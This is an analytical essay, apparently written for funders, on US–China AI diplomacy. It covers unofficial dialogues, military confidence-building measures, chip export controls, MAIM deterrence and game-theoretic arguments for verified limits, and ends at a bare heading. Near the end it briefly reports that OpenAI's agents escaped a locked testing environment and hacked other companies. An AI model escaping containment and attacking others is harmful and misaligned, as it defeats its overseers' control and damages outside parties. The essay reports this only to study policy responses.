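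Unofficial talks can continue when an election ends official ones. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them, but that it did not seem very interested. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from a security research centre in Beijing, reports that unofficial dialogues continued quietly over the same years. Their participants could preserve contacts and unfinished ideas until a government wanted them again.

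It is less clear whether the dialogues helped bring the governments back into talks. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, had prompted the new discussions. The dialogues may have given officials useful material but not the motive to resume talks. This approach can also fail if a new administration distrusts people it associates with its opponents. Ruhl notes that some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal, and suggests including more conservatives.

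Ruhl thinks the strongest mechanism is raising an issue's importance in several governments at once. An American foundation can pay think tanks to warn the US government about a danger, but it usually cannot do the same in China. It can, however, pay for a meeting where foreign scientists convince a respected Chinese scientist of the danger, and that scientist can then raise it with senior officials. Matthew Evangelista, who studied contacts between Soviet and Western scientists during the Cold War, argued that Soviet centralisation sometimes helped such efforts, because a general secretary who was convinced could overrule the military. Ruhl thinks something similar could happen under Xi Jinping, although he calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

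The message can easily lose force on its way up to leaders, especially if it looks foreign. People who attended the official talks in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A Chinese scientist might get a better hearing at home than an American diplomat, but officials could still be suspicious of an idea she picked up at a meeting with an American sponsor. Ruhl would prefer sponsors from neutral countries, and would have participants ask the other side what it thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do.

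The seventh mechanism is crisis contact. People who know each other can talk when official lines go unanswered, and pass what they hear to their governments. A former American policymaker told Ruhl that the Chinese fears behind the 2020 scare in the South China Sea first reached Washington through unofficial dialogues. This can fail if a participant has lost touch with senior officials or is afraid to speak.

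### A suspicious build-up of computing power

Ruhl gives a hypothetical example of how crisis contact could work for AI. Intelligence agencies in State A notice that State B has gathered a huge amount of computing power and conclude that B is about to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world. They don't know if this is right, so people from A who have attended dialogues call eminent AI scientists in B.

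If the scientists say that A has misread the evidence, A's leaders may calm down. If the scientists suggest that a training run is coming and may be unsafe, A can raise the alarm internationally and then ask B for reassurance about safety, or for a pause so that other governments have time to respond. In Ruhl's example, this pressure might delay a secret and unsafe deployment.

How much the call achieves depends on whether the scientists know the truth and are willing to tell it. Suppose A's analysts think there is a 50% chance that the computers are for a risky run and a 50% chance that they are for ordinary commercial work. Suppose also that if the work is ordinary, a scientist in B will say so 90% of the time and give a mistaken warning the other 10%. The table uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show what A should believe after the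 call.

| Chance that the scientist would call a risky run ordinary | A's estimate of a risky run after reassurance | A's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the scientist would usually miss or conceal a risky run. Reassurance from this scientist lowers A's estimate only from 50% to 40%, while a warning raises it to 80%. When a scientist might be under orders, or might not have heard about a secret project, warnings shift A's estimate much more than reassurance does. This is a problem for the theory, because a security dilemma is easier to escape when rivals can reassure each other. In the last row, the scientist gives the same answers whatever the truth is, so A learns nothing from the call.

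Calling more people helps if they know different things. In the third row, reassurance from two scientists who judge independently would lower the estimate to about 31%. If both repeat the same official line, the second call adds no information. A would also have to check their answers against physical evidence, such as deliveries of chips.

The scientists may have strong reasons not to answer. Telling a foreign contact about a secret national project could end their careers or put them in prison. Even an honest warning might make things worse if it led A's leaders to speed up their own project. A call that leads only B to pause is hardly neutral, unless B's scientists can ask A the same questions and get answers. Governments would depend less on personal favours if they agreed in advance what they would tell each other.

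### Confidence-building measures for military AI

Agreements of this kind have a long history in military affairs. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre considered how to adapt them in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Carnegie Corporation, which had supported the research behind Nunn–Lugar, paid for the project.

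The measures that Horowitz and Scharre discuss include sharing information, inviting observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military forces, and limiting what those forces do. These measures differ from arms control, in which states give up certain weapons or uses of weapons. The measures allow the rivalry to continue and are meant to ensure that any war begins with a deliberate decision.

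One proposed measure is an international autonomous incidents agreement, based on the 1972 agreement that regulated encounters between American and Soviet ships. An American and a Chinese drone boat might meet in the South China Sea, and the Chinese boat might suddenly turn towards the American one. American officers would not be able to tell whether someone ordered the turn or the software reacted badly. If the boat had lost contact with its operators, Chinese officers might be unable to call it back.

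An agreement could set rules for how drone boats behave near each other, require notice before a country sends them into disputed waters, and provide a hotline for urgent questions. Each navy could see whether the other's boats kept their distance, even though it could not inspect their software. CNAS also suggests that each state could promise that its drones will fire only if fired upon, which would prevent drones from starting a battle if every state kept the promise.

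Founders Pledge funded more detailed work on this idea. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on a draft report that examined the wording of existing US–China agreements. A 2014 memorandum on military encounters appears to define "military vessel" in a way that excludes uncrewed ones, so the rules might not cover the drone boats in the example. The finished report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), recommends amending such agreements and creating a signal to show that operators have lost control of a drone. It treats remotely piloted and autonomous drones alike because they differ mostly in their software, which outsiders cannot see.

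A second proposal is a promise that humans will control every decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would rule out a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The benefit is that a software fault could not start a nuclear war by itself. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation as a deterrent. CNAS points out that without it, that government might be more tempted to strike first or launch in response to a false alarm.

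Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says the agreement took a year of grinding diplomacy. It may not have changed either country's plans, since Horowitz and Scharre expected most states to sign such a promise only if they already intended to keep human control. Its value may lie more in showing that the two countries could agree. Sullivan described it to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal".

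Measures like these are hard to negotiate and easy to break. The 2024 CNAS report finds that successful ones have been rare, and that they cannot stop a government that wants to escalate. In a crisis, one side might treat a broken promise as a reason to retaliate. Recent diplomacy also gives little reason for optimism about broader rules. In February 2026, the US and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

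Some proposed measures are also less neutral than they look. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that militaries could share methods for testing AI systems, which would reduce accidents. But better tests would also help a rival build more reliable weapons. A funder would have to decide whether a rival's drones are more dangerous when they are reliable or unreliable, and the answer might depend on which side the funder is on.

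### Safety research that rivals can share

The same problem arises when scientists discuss the safety of civilian AI. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers a country could face if it cooperates with a rival on safety research. The work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to cause damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

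They then apply these tests to four areas of research.

| Area | What rivals could work on | Why it might give little away | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | It checks a claim without improving the model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident, or standards for safety plans | It writes down what both sides already know | Governments could push for standards that favour their own companies |
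| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, or a shared computing centre | General testing software need not contain secrets | A rival could use it to build more powerful models |
| Evaluation | Tests for false or biased answers | They reveal little about national security | Tests for dangerous abilities could show a rival how to bring them out |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can probably cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation. They don't tell them to avoid the last two, because much depends on the exact project. A joint test for biased answers would probably be safer than joint work on verification that let engineers study each other's chips.

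Evaluation is a harder case because testers try to get a model's best performance. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers who find a similar trick for cyberattacks learn more about how dangerous the model is, but also how to make it a better attacker. A funder can judge the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described by whether it would reveal such tricks. The two countries could agree that developers should test for cyberattack skills before release without sharing how their testers draw out those skills.

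Some Chinese experts favour cooperating first on dangers from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. An article from Tsinghua CISS calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and suggests beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Both governments have reason to fear a group that uses AI to make a pathogen. But some of what experts know about these subjects could help an attacker, so not every technical detail is safe to share, even when the goal is agreed.

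Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between government specialists, with no bargaining at first. Limits on which models companies may release could come later, if trust grows. This approach makes talks politically easier, but they might succeed for years without either country giving up anything dangerous.

The analysis by Bucknall and colleagues mostly covers the risks of cooperation and leaves its specific benefits in each area for later research. But a topic can be safe to cooperate on because it is unimportant. For example, two delegations might agree on a definition of "AI incident" and then never report any incidents. A funder choosing a topic therefore also has to ask what either government would do differently if the work succeeded.

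### What the advocates concede

The advocates are fairly open about how little they have proved. Ruhl says he set out to describe how dialogues can work, without making a definitive case that they do. He writes that his analysis "only partly validates" the seven mechanisms. He does not rank them overall, though he thinks raising an issue's importance is the strongest. He mentions a study suggesting that unofficial efforts make official mediation about 1.2 times as effective, but calls the evidence weak because organisers may choose disputes that are easier to settle. His employer is also one of the largest funders of this kind of diplomacy, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

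A plan can seem plausible at every step and still usually fail. Suppose participants must learn something useful, report it accurately, reach the right official, and persuade that official to act. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan works only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Having seven mechanisms improves the odds less than it might seem, because most of them depend on the same few people having access to officials and would fail together if that access disappeared.

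A 24% chance could still justify a grant if the meeting is cheap and the possible benefit is large, but the figure is invented and nobody has measured the real one. Horowitz and Scharre offer their proposals only as preliminary ideas for further study and do not specifically advocate them.

Ruhl also lists questions that a funder would want answered before expanding this work. He does not know which mechanisms matter most for new technologies such as AI, how well lessons from the Soviet Union apply to China, or how many dialogues are enough. An extra meeting might bring in a scientist whom no one else had reached, or it might only gather people who already meet elsewhere.

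## The case for strengthening one side

Neutral measures leave open who will build the most powerful AI, a question some funders and advisers think is too important to ignore. They want the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China, and they count grants that protect this lead as safety work.

### What a lead could buy

Suppose an American developer expects to finish a powerful system eight months before any Chinese developer can. It could spend several of those months on tests, repairs and protection against theft and still finish first, which would be impossible with a two-week lead. A longer lead makes it easier to take precautions. Supporters of this position see extending the American lead as more realistic than ending the rivalry, because American developers are ahead now.

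The argument is weakest where it assumes that a country with extra time would use it. American companies also compete with each other. If a company's nearest rival is another Californian firm two months behind, it would lose first place by pausing for three months, even if the United States led China by eight. The leading companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. A national lead would make such a rule easier to defend in Congress, but someone would still have to write it. Officials could also use the lead differently, by trading chips for safety commitments from Beijing.

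Supporters also think powerful AI is safer in the hands of democracies. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) urges Washington to favour democratic buyers over authoritarian states, which it says will probably use AI against democratic norms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the research group Dan Hendrycks directs, says smuggled chips have powered Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. Courts, elections and a free press give citizens some chance of stopping a government that misuses AI, whereas the rulers of a one-party state with powerful AI might never lose power.

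This is a good argument about misuse, but it has less to do with AI that escapes its developers' control, because holding elections does not make a country's models do what their designers intended. American policy also does not favor only democracies. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. He recommends further partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both monarchies, provided that neither overtakes the United States.

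A funder also has to ask whether restrictions could widen the lead by slowing the follower, speeding up the leader, or both. CNAS points out that factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. When sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and others had ordered. CNAS counts this as a benefit. A funder whose main worry is catastrophe might not, because faster American progress also leaves everyone less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

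### Grants to American think tanks

AI safety money already supports work of this kind, although the largest funder gave quite different reasons for its first big grant. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought the total to about $102 million.

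Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to have better advice about AI. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents, and warned that "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make the most important risks much worse.

CSET was soon publishing advice on how to preserve a technological advantage. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as the weakest point in China's chip supply. One Dutch company, ASML, made all of the most advanced machines, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan supplied the next best kind. Khan calculated that without these machines and other allied equipment, Chinese factories could eventually make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, while leading AI chips had features of 16 nanometres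 or less. He thought China would probably depend on American and allied equipment for at least another decade. He also listed the drawbacks of withholding it, including lost revenue, companies moving abroad and Chinese retaliation.

His colleague Carrick Flynn gave Washington more direct advice in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He made chipmaking equipment the priority and advised against broad controls on the chips themselves until equipment controls were in place. Otherwise, he warned, China would build its own chip industry. He gave the example of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, Chinese engineers used a local design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. By July 2020 Flynn and Khan were publicly calling for stricter equipment controls, and Export Compliance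 Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020) reports their warning that success would depend on allies.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also received large grants. Good Ventures lists two three-year grants, one of $5,149,398 from July 2022 (*Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*) and a later one of $8,324,325. Both were for AI policy and governance in general. Egan's 2025 report for CNAS, which thanks Open Philanthropy for its support, recommends tougher enforcement of export controls. The 2026 report on chip shortages, which thanks Coefficient Giving, supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It also recommends that only approved chip designers be able to buy high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

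The link to chip policy is weaker at RAND, which Matheny now leads. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. He spent some of it on a new centre for research on China and some on training people for technology policy. Four other gifts to RAND, of $6 million, $5.5 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, bring the total to $29.5 million. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of these gifts do not include a position on chips.

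The clearest case is Coefficient Giving's support for the *AI Chip Export Control Initiative* at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on security risks from new technologies. The project is meant to find out why companies fail to comply with the controls and to design a better enforcement programme. Its stated aim is "safeguarding U.S. national competitiveness". A funder who pays for this project has chosen a side on at least one issue, whatever the funder's wider purpose.

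### What the money can take credit for

The dates don't support crediting AI safety donors with US chip policy, even though the grants, recommendations and laws seem to fit that account. Egan traces controls on chipmaking equipment for China back to 2019, and Khan noted that year that Washington already had advanced lithography on its control list, though it often granted licences. CSET did not invent the idea, but it probably helped officials understand which machines mattered and why they needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

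The government also departed from CSET's advice in October 2022, when it restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment together. Flynn had wanted equipment controls in place first.

Matheny had ways to reach policymakers besides CSET. While he led it, he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, and he later worked in the White House. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) recommended that the president use export controls judiciously and aim them at specific targets. CSET may have increased Matheny's influence, but Open Philanthropy chose him partly because officials already respected him.

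CSET and CNAS also have other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $275,000 grant to CSET in 2024. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, says CNAS received about $4 million from the US government, $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors and $2.8 million from foreign governments and the European Union between 2019 and 2023. Some of these donors have their own reasons to favour a strong American position. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control and takes no institutional positions, so its reports represent only their authors' views.

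Grants to the same think tanks have also paid for neutral measures. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a $101,187 grant for American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to study confidence-building measures. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* describes one grant that covers both research on competition with China and unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts.

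Open Philanthropy can reasonably take credit for CSET's existence, since it paid to launch the center, and for giving particular analysts time to write. It can take only a small and uncertain share of the credit or blame for the controls. A funder that makes a broad grant to a security think tank also lets the analysts decide what to recommend. Open Philanthropy began by worrying about the pursuit of superiority, and six years later its money supported a report subtitled "Strengthening American AI Leadership". Those positions may be consistent, if leadership allows more time for safety, but the analysts may care about American leadership for its own sake.

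### Deterrence instead of victory

A very large lead could itself be dangerous, which is the starting point of *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. If leaders in Beijing believed that an American project was about to produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task), they might expect to be at Washington's mercy. They would then have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

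Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of escalating responses. A state could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then use cyberattacks to disable the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They argue that this threat already makes an open bid for dominance very risky, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make this deterrent more stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals verify some of what happens inside.

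This strategy depends on the United States being strong but not trying to win outright. It also includes making more AI chips in America and tracking chips to keep them from terrorists. A funder who accepted this strategy might pay for research on how to detect secret training runs, how to secure data centres, or which kinds of sabotage would be least likely to start a war.

Critics doubt that MAIM's threat of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. In a 2025 commentary, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to the comparison and warned that the doctrine could encourage pre-emptive attacks. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so a government that can still strike back after an attack, for example from submarines, can wait when it is unsure what a warning means. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because sabotage is useful only before the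 rival finishes its system. A false alarm could therefore lead to an attack on a harmless project.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because a training run for a commercial chatbot could use the same chips in the same building as one for a decisive military advantage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has argued that MAIM would need clearer red lines. If an attack delayed the project by only a few weeks, the attacker would have risked war for little gain. A nuclear-armed government might not treat a missile strike on its territory as a limited act.

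Defenders of MAIM reply that governments will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine for it, so rules and warnings can only help. I expect that to be true of spying and cyberattacks, which rivals already use against each other.

 Bombing a data centre is different, because leaders might never seriously consider it unless a respected strategy had made it look normal.

### When pressure backfires

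The dispute over MAIM depends on an older question about how governments respond to pressure. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out two answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

In the spiral model, the rival is caught in the security dilemma. Pressure frightens it into building more, so the sensible policy is to reassure it. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to gain at the other side's expense and looks for signs of weakness. Concessions encourage it to push further, so the sensible policy is to stand firm.

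The models therefore imply opposite policies on chip controls. Outsiders cannot see directly whether Chinese leaders are frightened or ambitious, but the models predict different behaviour.

| What to look at | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| After a new restriction | The rival retaliates and builds faster | The rival backs down or becomes more careful |
| After a restriction ends | The rival slows down or makes a concession of its own | The rival takes the benefit and demands more |
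| Timing of the rival's build-up | It speeds up after threatening moves by the other side | It speeds up when the other side looks weak |
| What the rival's officials tell each other | They fear attack or isolation | They see an opportunity |

A government can be both frightened and ambitious. A rival may also follow a long-term plan that hardly responds to what outsiders do, which fits neither model. Export controls send a message, but they also take away equipment. They could therefore provoke the reaction that the spiral model predicts and still work, if the rival tries harder but cannot make the chips.

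### What the chip controls have done

The early controls had large gaps. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS 2025) describes how Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the Commerce Department considered nearly as good for training AI. The government closed that gap in October 2023 and tightened the rules again in December 2024 and January 2025.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite export controls, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). In its endorsement of the Chip Security Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses a single figure of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion. The range is more informative because the controls mostly worked if the low estimate is right, but failed to stop large-scale smuggling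 if the high one is.

Chinese developers still seem to be short of chips. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* puts Chinese AI chips at least one generation behind American ones, and IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* credits the equipment controls with a significant setback to Chinese production. Liang's statement is more persuasive than American Compass's assessment because he was describing a problem at his own company, while American Compass wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

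The shortage has not produced an equally large gap between models. Egan notes that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released a little more than four months later. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

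A follower needs less computing power than a leader, which helps explain the difference. By Egan's figures, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a developer seven months behind needs only about 55% of what the leader used. It may also be able to train its model on the leader's outputs. The controls may do more to limit how many people can use Chinese models, and how many experiments Chinese researchers can run, than to delay each new model. Those limits matter for economic and military competition, but they add less to the time an American developer could safely pause than delays to new models would.

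Beijing has meanwhile invested close to $100 billion in domestic chips through its main state chip fund, according to Egan. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American chipmaking tools, partly because customers no longer trust American suppliers. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2025) similarly argues that the controls have helped China close the gap and have cost American companies revenue they need for research. Nvidia reported losing $5.5 billion from the restrictions on one chip, the H20.

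Another CSIS report, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disagrees. It compares chipmaking equipment with electric cars, where Chinese companies caught up quickly without export controls to spur them. Tesla helped by building a factory in Shanghai and working with local suppliers. The report attributes China's slower progress in chipmaking equipment to the difficulty of the technology. If that is right, selling more equipment to China could speed up its industry instead of keeping it dependent.

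The history of the chip fund gives each side some support. Beijing set it up in 2014, years before the main American controls, so it wanted its own industry anyway. But the 2024 funding round was about as large as the previous two combined, as one would expect if the controls had added urgency. Even Coefficient Giving's grantees disagree. Flynn warned that chip controls would push China to make its own chips, while CNAS now argues that Beijing will spend billions with or without the controls.

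Beijing has also retaliated, as Khan warned it might. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials used in electronics and weapons. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. This looks much more like a spiral than a rival backing down, although the truce suggests that neither government wanted to keep escalating.

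When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The spiral model predicts that such a concession would bring some relief and a slower build-up. But Washington had blocked the same chip a few months earlier, so Chinese officials had little reason to rely on continued access. They may have been following a plan for self-sufficiency that no American concession would change, or earlier pressure may have destroyed the trust necessary for a concession to work.

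The export controls have probably made computing power scarcer in China, while also prompting some retaliation and a stronger push for domestic chips. There is much weaker evidence that they have added many months to the American lead in models. The evidence also does not show that American developers would spend any extra time on safety.

### How much extra lead would be enough

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what a restriction would have to achieve. Suppose American developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers are 30 months from it, so the Americans lead by six months. A new restriction would delay the Chinese developers by *d* months if nothing else changed, but it also leads Beijing to increase its effort, which speeds them up by a fraction *g*. They now need (30 + *d*) / (1 + *g*) months.

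The lead stays at six months if *d* = 30*g*, where *d* is the delay in months caused by the restriction and *g* is the fractional increase in Chinese developers' speed. For example, if extra effort makes them 10% faster, the restriction must delay them by three months to keep the lead unchanged. If half of any extra effort is wasted, they would need 20% more effort to become 10% faster.

If the restriction also makes war more likely, it must lengthen the American lead enough to offset that risk. Suppose each extra month would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if American developers spent it on safety, and there is a 50% chance that they would. Each extra month then reduces the chance of catastrophe by an average of 0.1 points. If the restriction raises the chance of an equally bad war by 0.5 points, it must lengthen the lead by five months, from six to 11, to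 offset the added risk.

| Increase in Chinese developers' speed | Delay needed to keep the 6-month lead | Delay needed for an 11-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | about 6.8 months |
| 10% | 3 months | 8.5 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 40% | 12 months | 19 months |

One of the two assumptions that matter most is whether developers would spend the extra time on safety. If they were certain to, the lead would have to grow by only two and a half months to offset the risk of war, but no increase would be enough if they were certain not to.

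The case for export controls also depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. If Chinese developers were 120 months away instead of 30, a 10% increase in speed would cancel a 12-month delay instead of a three-month one. New chip factories take years to build, so a restriction could work well for two or three years and then lose much of its effect. A funder who expects powerful AI soon therefore has a better reason to support controls than one who expects it in the 2040s. Controls on equipment are also a better choice than controls on chips if, as Flynn argued, equipment is harder to replace.

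### Whether talk of a race creates one

A restriction can lead a rival to increase its efforts, and so can the arguments people make for it. CNAS says its technology programme aims to help policymakers "win and manage the great power competition with China". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners even if no real race followed. Such rhetoric could also help start a race if Chinese officials treat American reports as evidence of Washington's intentions.

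Such language also makes companies sound like parts of a single national team. Google and OpenAI compete with each other for chips, staff and customers, as Chinese developers do. Saying "America is ahead" can make this commercial rivalry sound military and make it harder for any of the companies to argue for slowing down.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists regardless of what funders do. Beijing began its chip fund without help from AI safety donors, and American presidents would compete with China without a think tank's urging. Officials are also more likely to read a report that addresses their concerns.

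This reply is convincing about the rivalry as a whole, but it proves less about a particular grant. A funder cannot claim that a report is important enough to change export policy but too unimportant to affect how Chinese officials see American intentions. Both effects might be small, and the funder has to estimate both. The technical detail in a report could still matter more than its slogans, because officials who have already decided to restrict chips need to know which machines to control and can get slogans elsewhere.

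Much of the harmful language is also unnecessary. An analyst can defend location checks by arguing that exporters should obey the law and governments should know where powerful chips are, without claiming that the country must win a race. A funder can look into this before making a grant by reading the analysts' published work and asking them what they think a lead is for.

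## The case for funding limits that bind both sides

Dialogues and crisis channels can help governments understand each other, and a call after an accident might prevent a war. But they do not stop anyone from training an AI system that its developers cannot control. Funders who see such a system as the main danger want the United States and China to accept limits on AI development and a way to check on each other.

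These funders also doubt that an American lead would provide enough time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

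### When a promise is enough

Whether dialogue could be enough depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has a standard example for each possibility. In the tables below, the first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for the United States and the second how good it is for China, on an invented scale.

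The first table shows an assurance game.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An American president who was sure that China would hold back would get 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing, so there would be no reason to cheat. The president might still race out of fear that China would not hold back, because holding back alone gives 0. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A dialogue that raised the president's confidence from 60% to 70% could therefore change the decision.

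Changing the reward for racing alone from 3 to 5 produces a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the president does better by racing, whatever China does, and Chinese leaders face the same choice. So both countries race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 4. Reassurance does not help, because even a president who fully believed China's promise would gain by breaking America's.

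Verification can change this by reducing what a cheat expects to gain. Suppose a country that catches its rival cheating starts racing again, so the cheat gets 2 instead of 5. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 4 once *q* is above one-third. If racing alone were worth 10, the chance of detection would have to be above 75%. A further penalty worth 4 points, such as sanctions, would lower that threshold to 50%. Inspections therefore have to be better when leaders expect AI to be more decisive. They also have to catch the cheat while the other country still has time to respond.

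Once neither government gains by cheating, the second game turns into the first. Each government would keep the agreement if it expected the other to, so dialogue becomes useful again.

### Which game the governments are in

Journalists and researchers often assume the second game, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names it in the headline, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a similar definition of a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better to defect. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so the usual evidence, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, doesn't show which game they are in.

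It would be more useful to know what leaders think the winner of a race would get. If they expect a powerful system to escape the control of whoever builds it, winning is dangerous and they are probably in an assurance game. If they expect to control the system and dominate their rivals, they are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump has given signs of both beliefs. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) cites his remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understands the danger of losing control. His talk of winning the AI race suggests the second belief.

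Conduct may be better evidence of a government's intentions than speeches. A government that wants mutual restraint has a reason to accept inspections that protect its other secrets, while one that plans to cheat will keep finding objections. But conduct can still be hard to interpret decades later. If Soviet officials thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick, better assurance might have stopped their build-up, but if they wanted an advantage, only inspections and penalties could have stopped it.

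Payoffs can also change. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI paused despite strong competitive pressure, apparently because its own system had become a more immediate worry than its competitors. A government might react the same way to an accident at home, although one company's short pause is weak evidence of what a state would do.

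A funder who cannot tell which game the governments are in has good reason to support verification, because it raises confidence in the first game and deters cheating in the second. But in both tables, each government prefers mutual restraint to a race. Leaders who think the dangers are small might prefer the race, and then there would be no agreement to verify. Scher and colleagues judge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. If that is still true, grants that help officials understand the risks have to come before, or at least alongside, grants for inspectors.

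### A draft agreement

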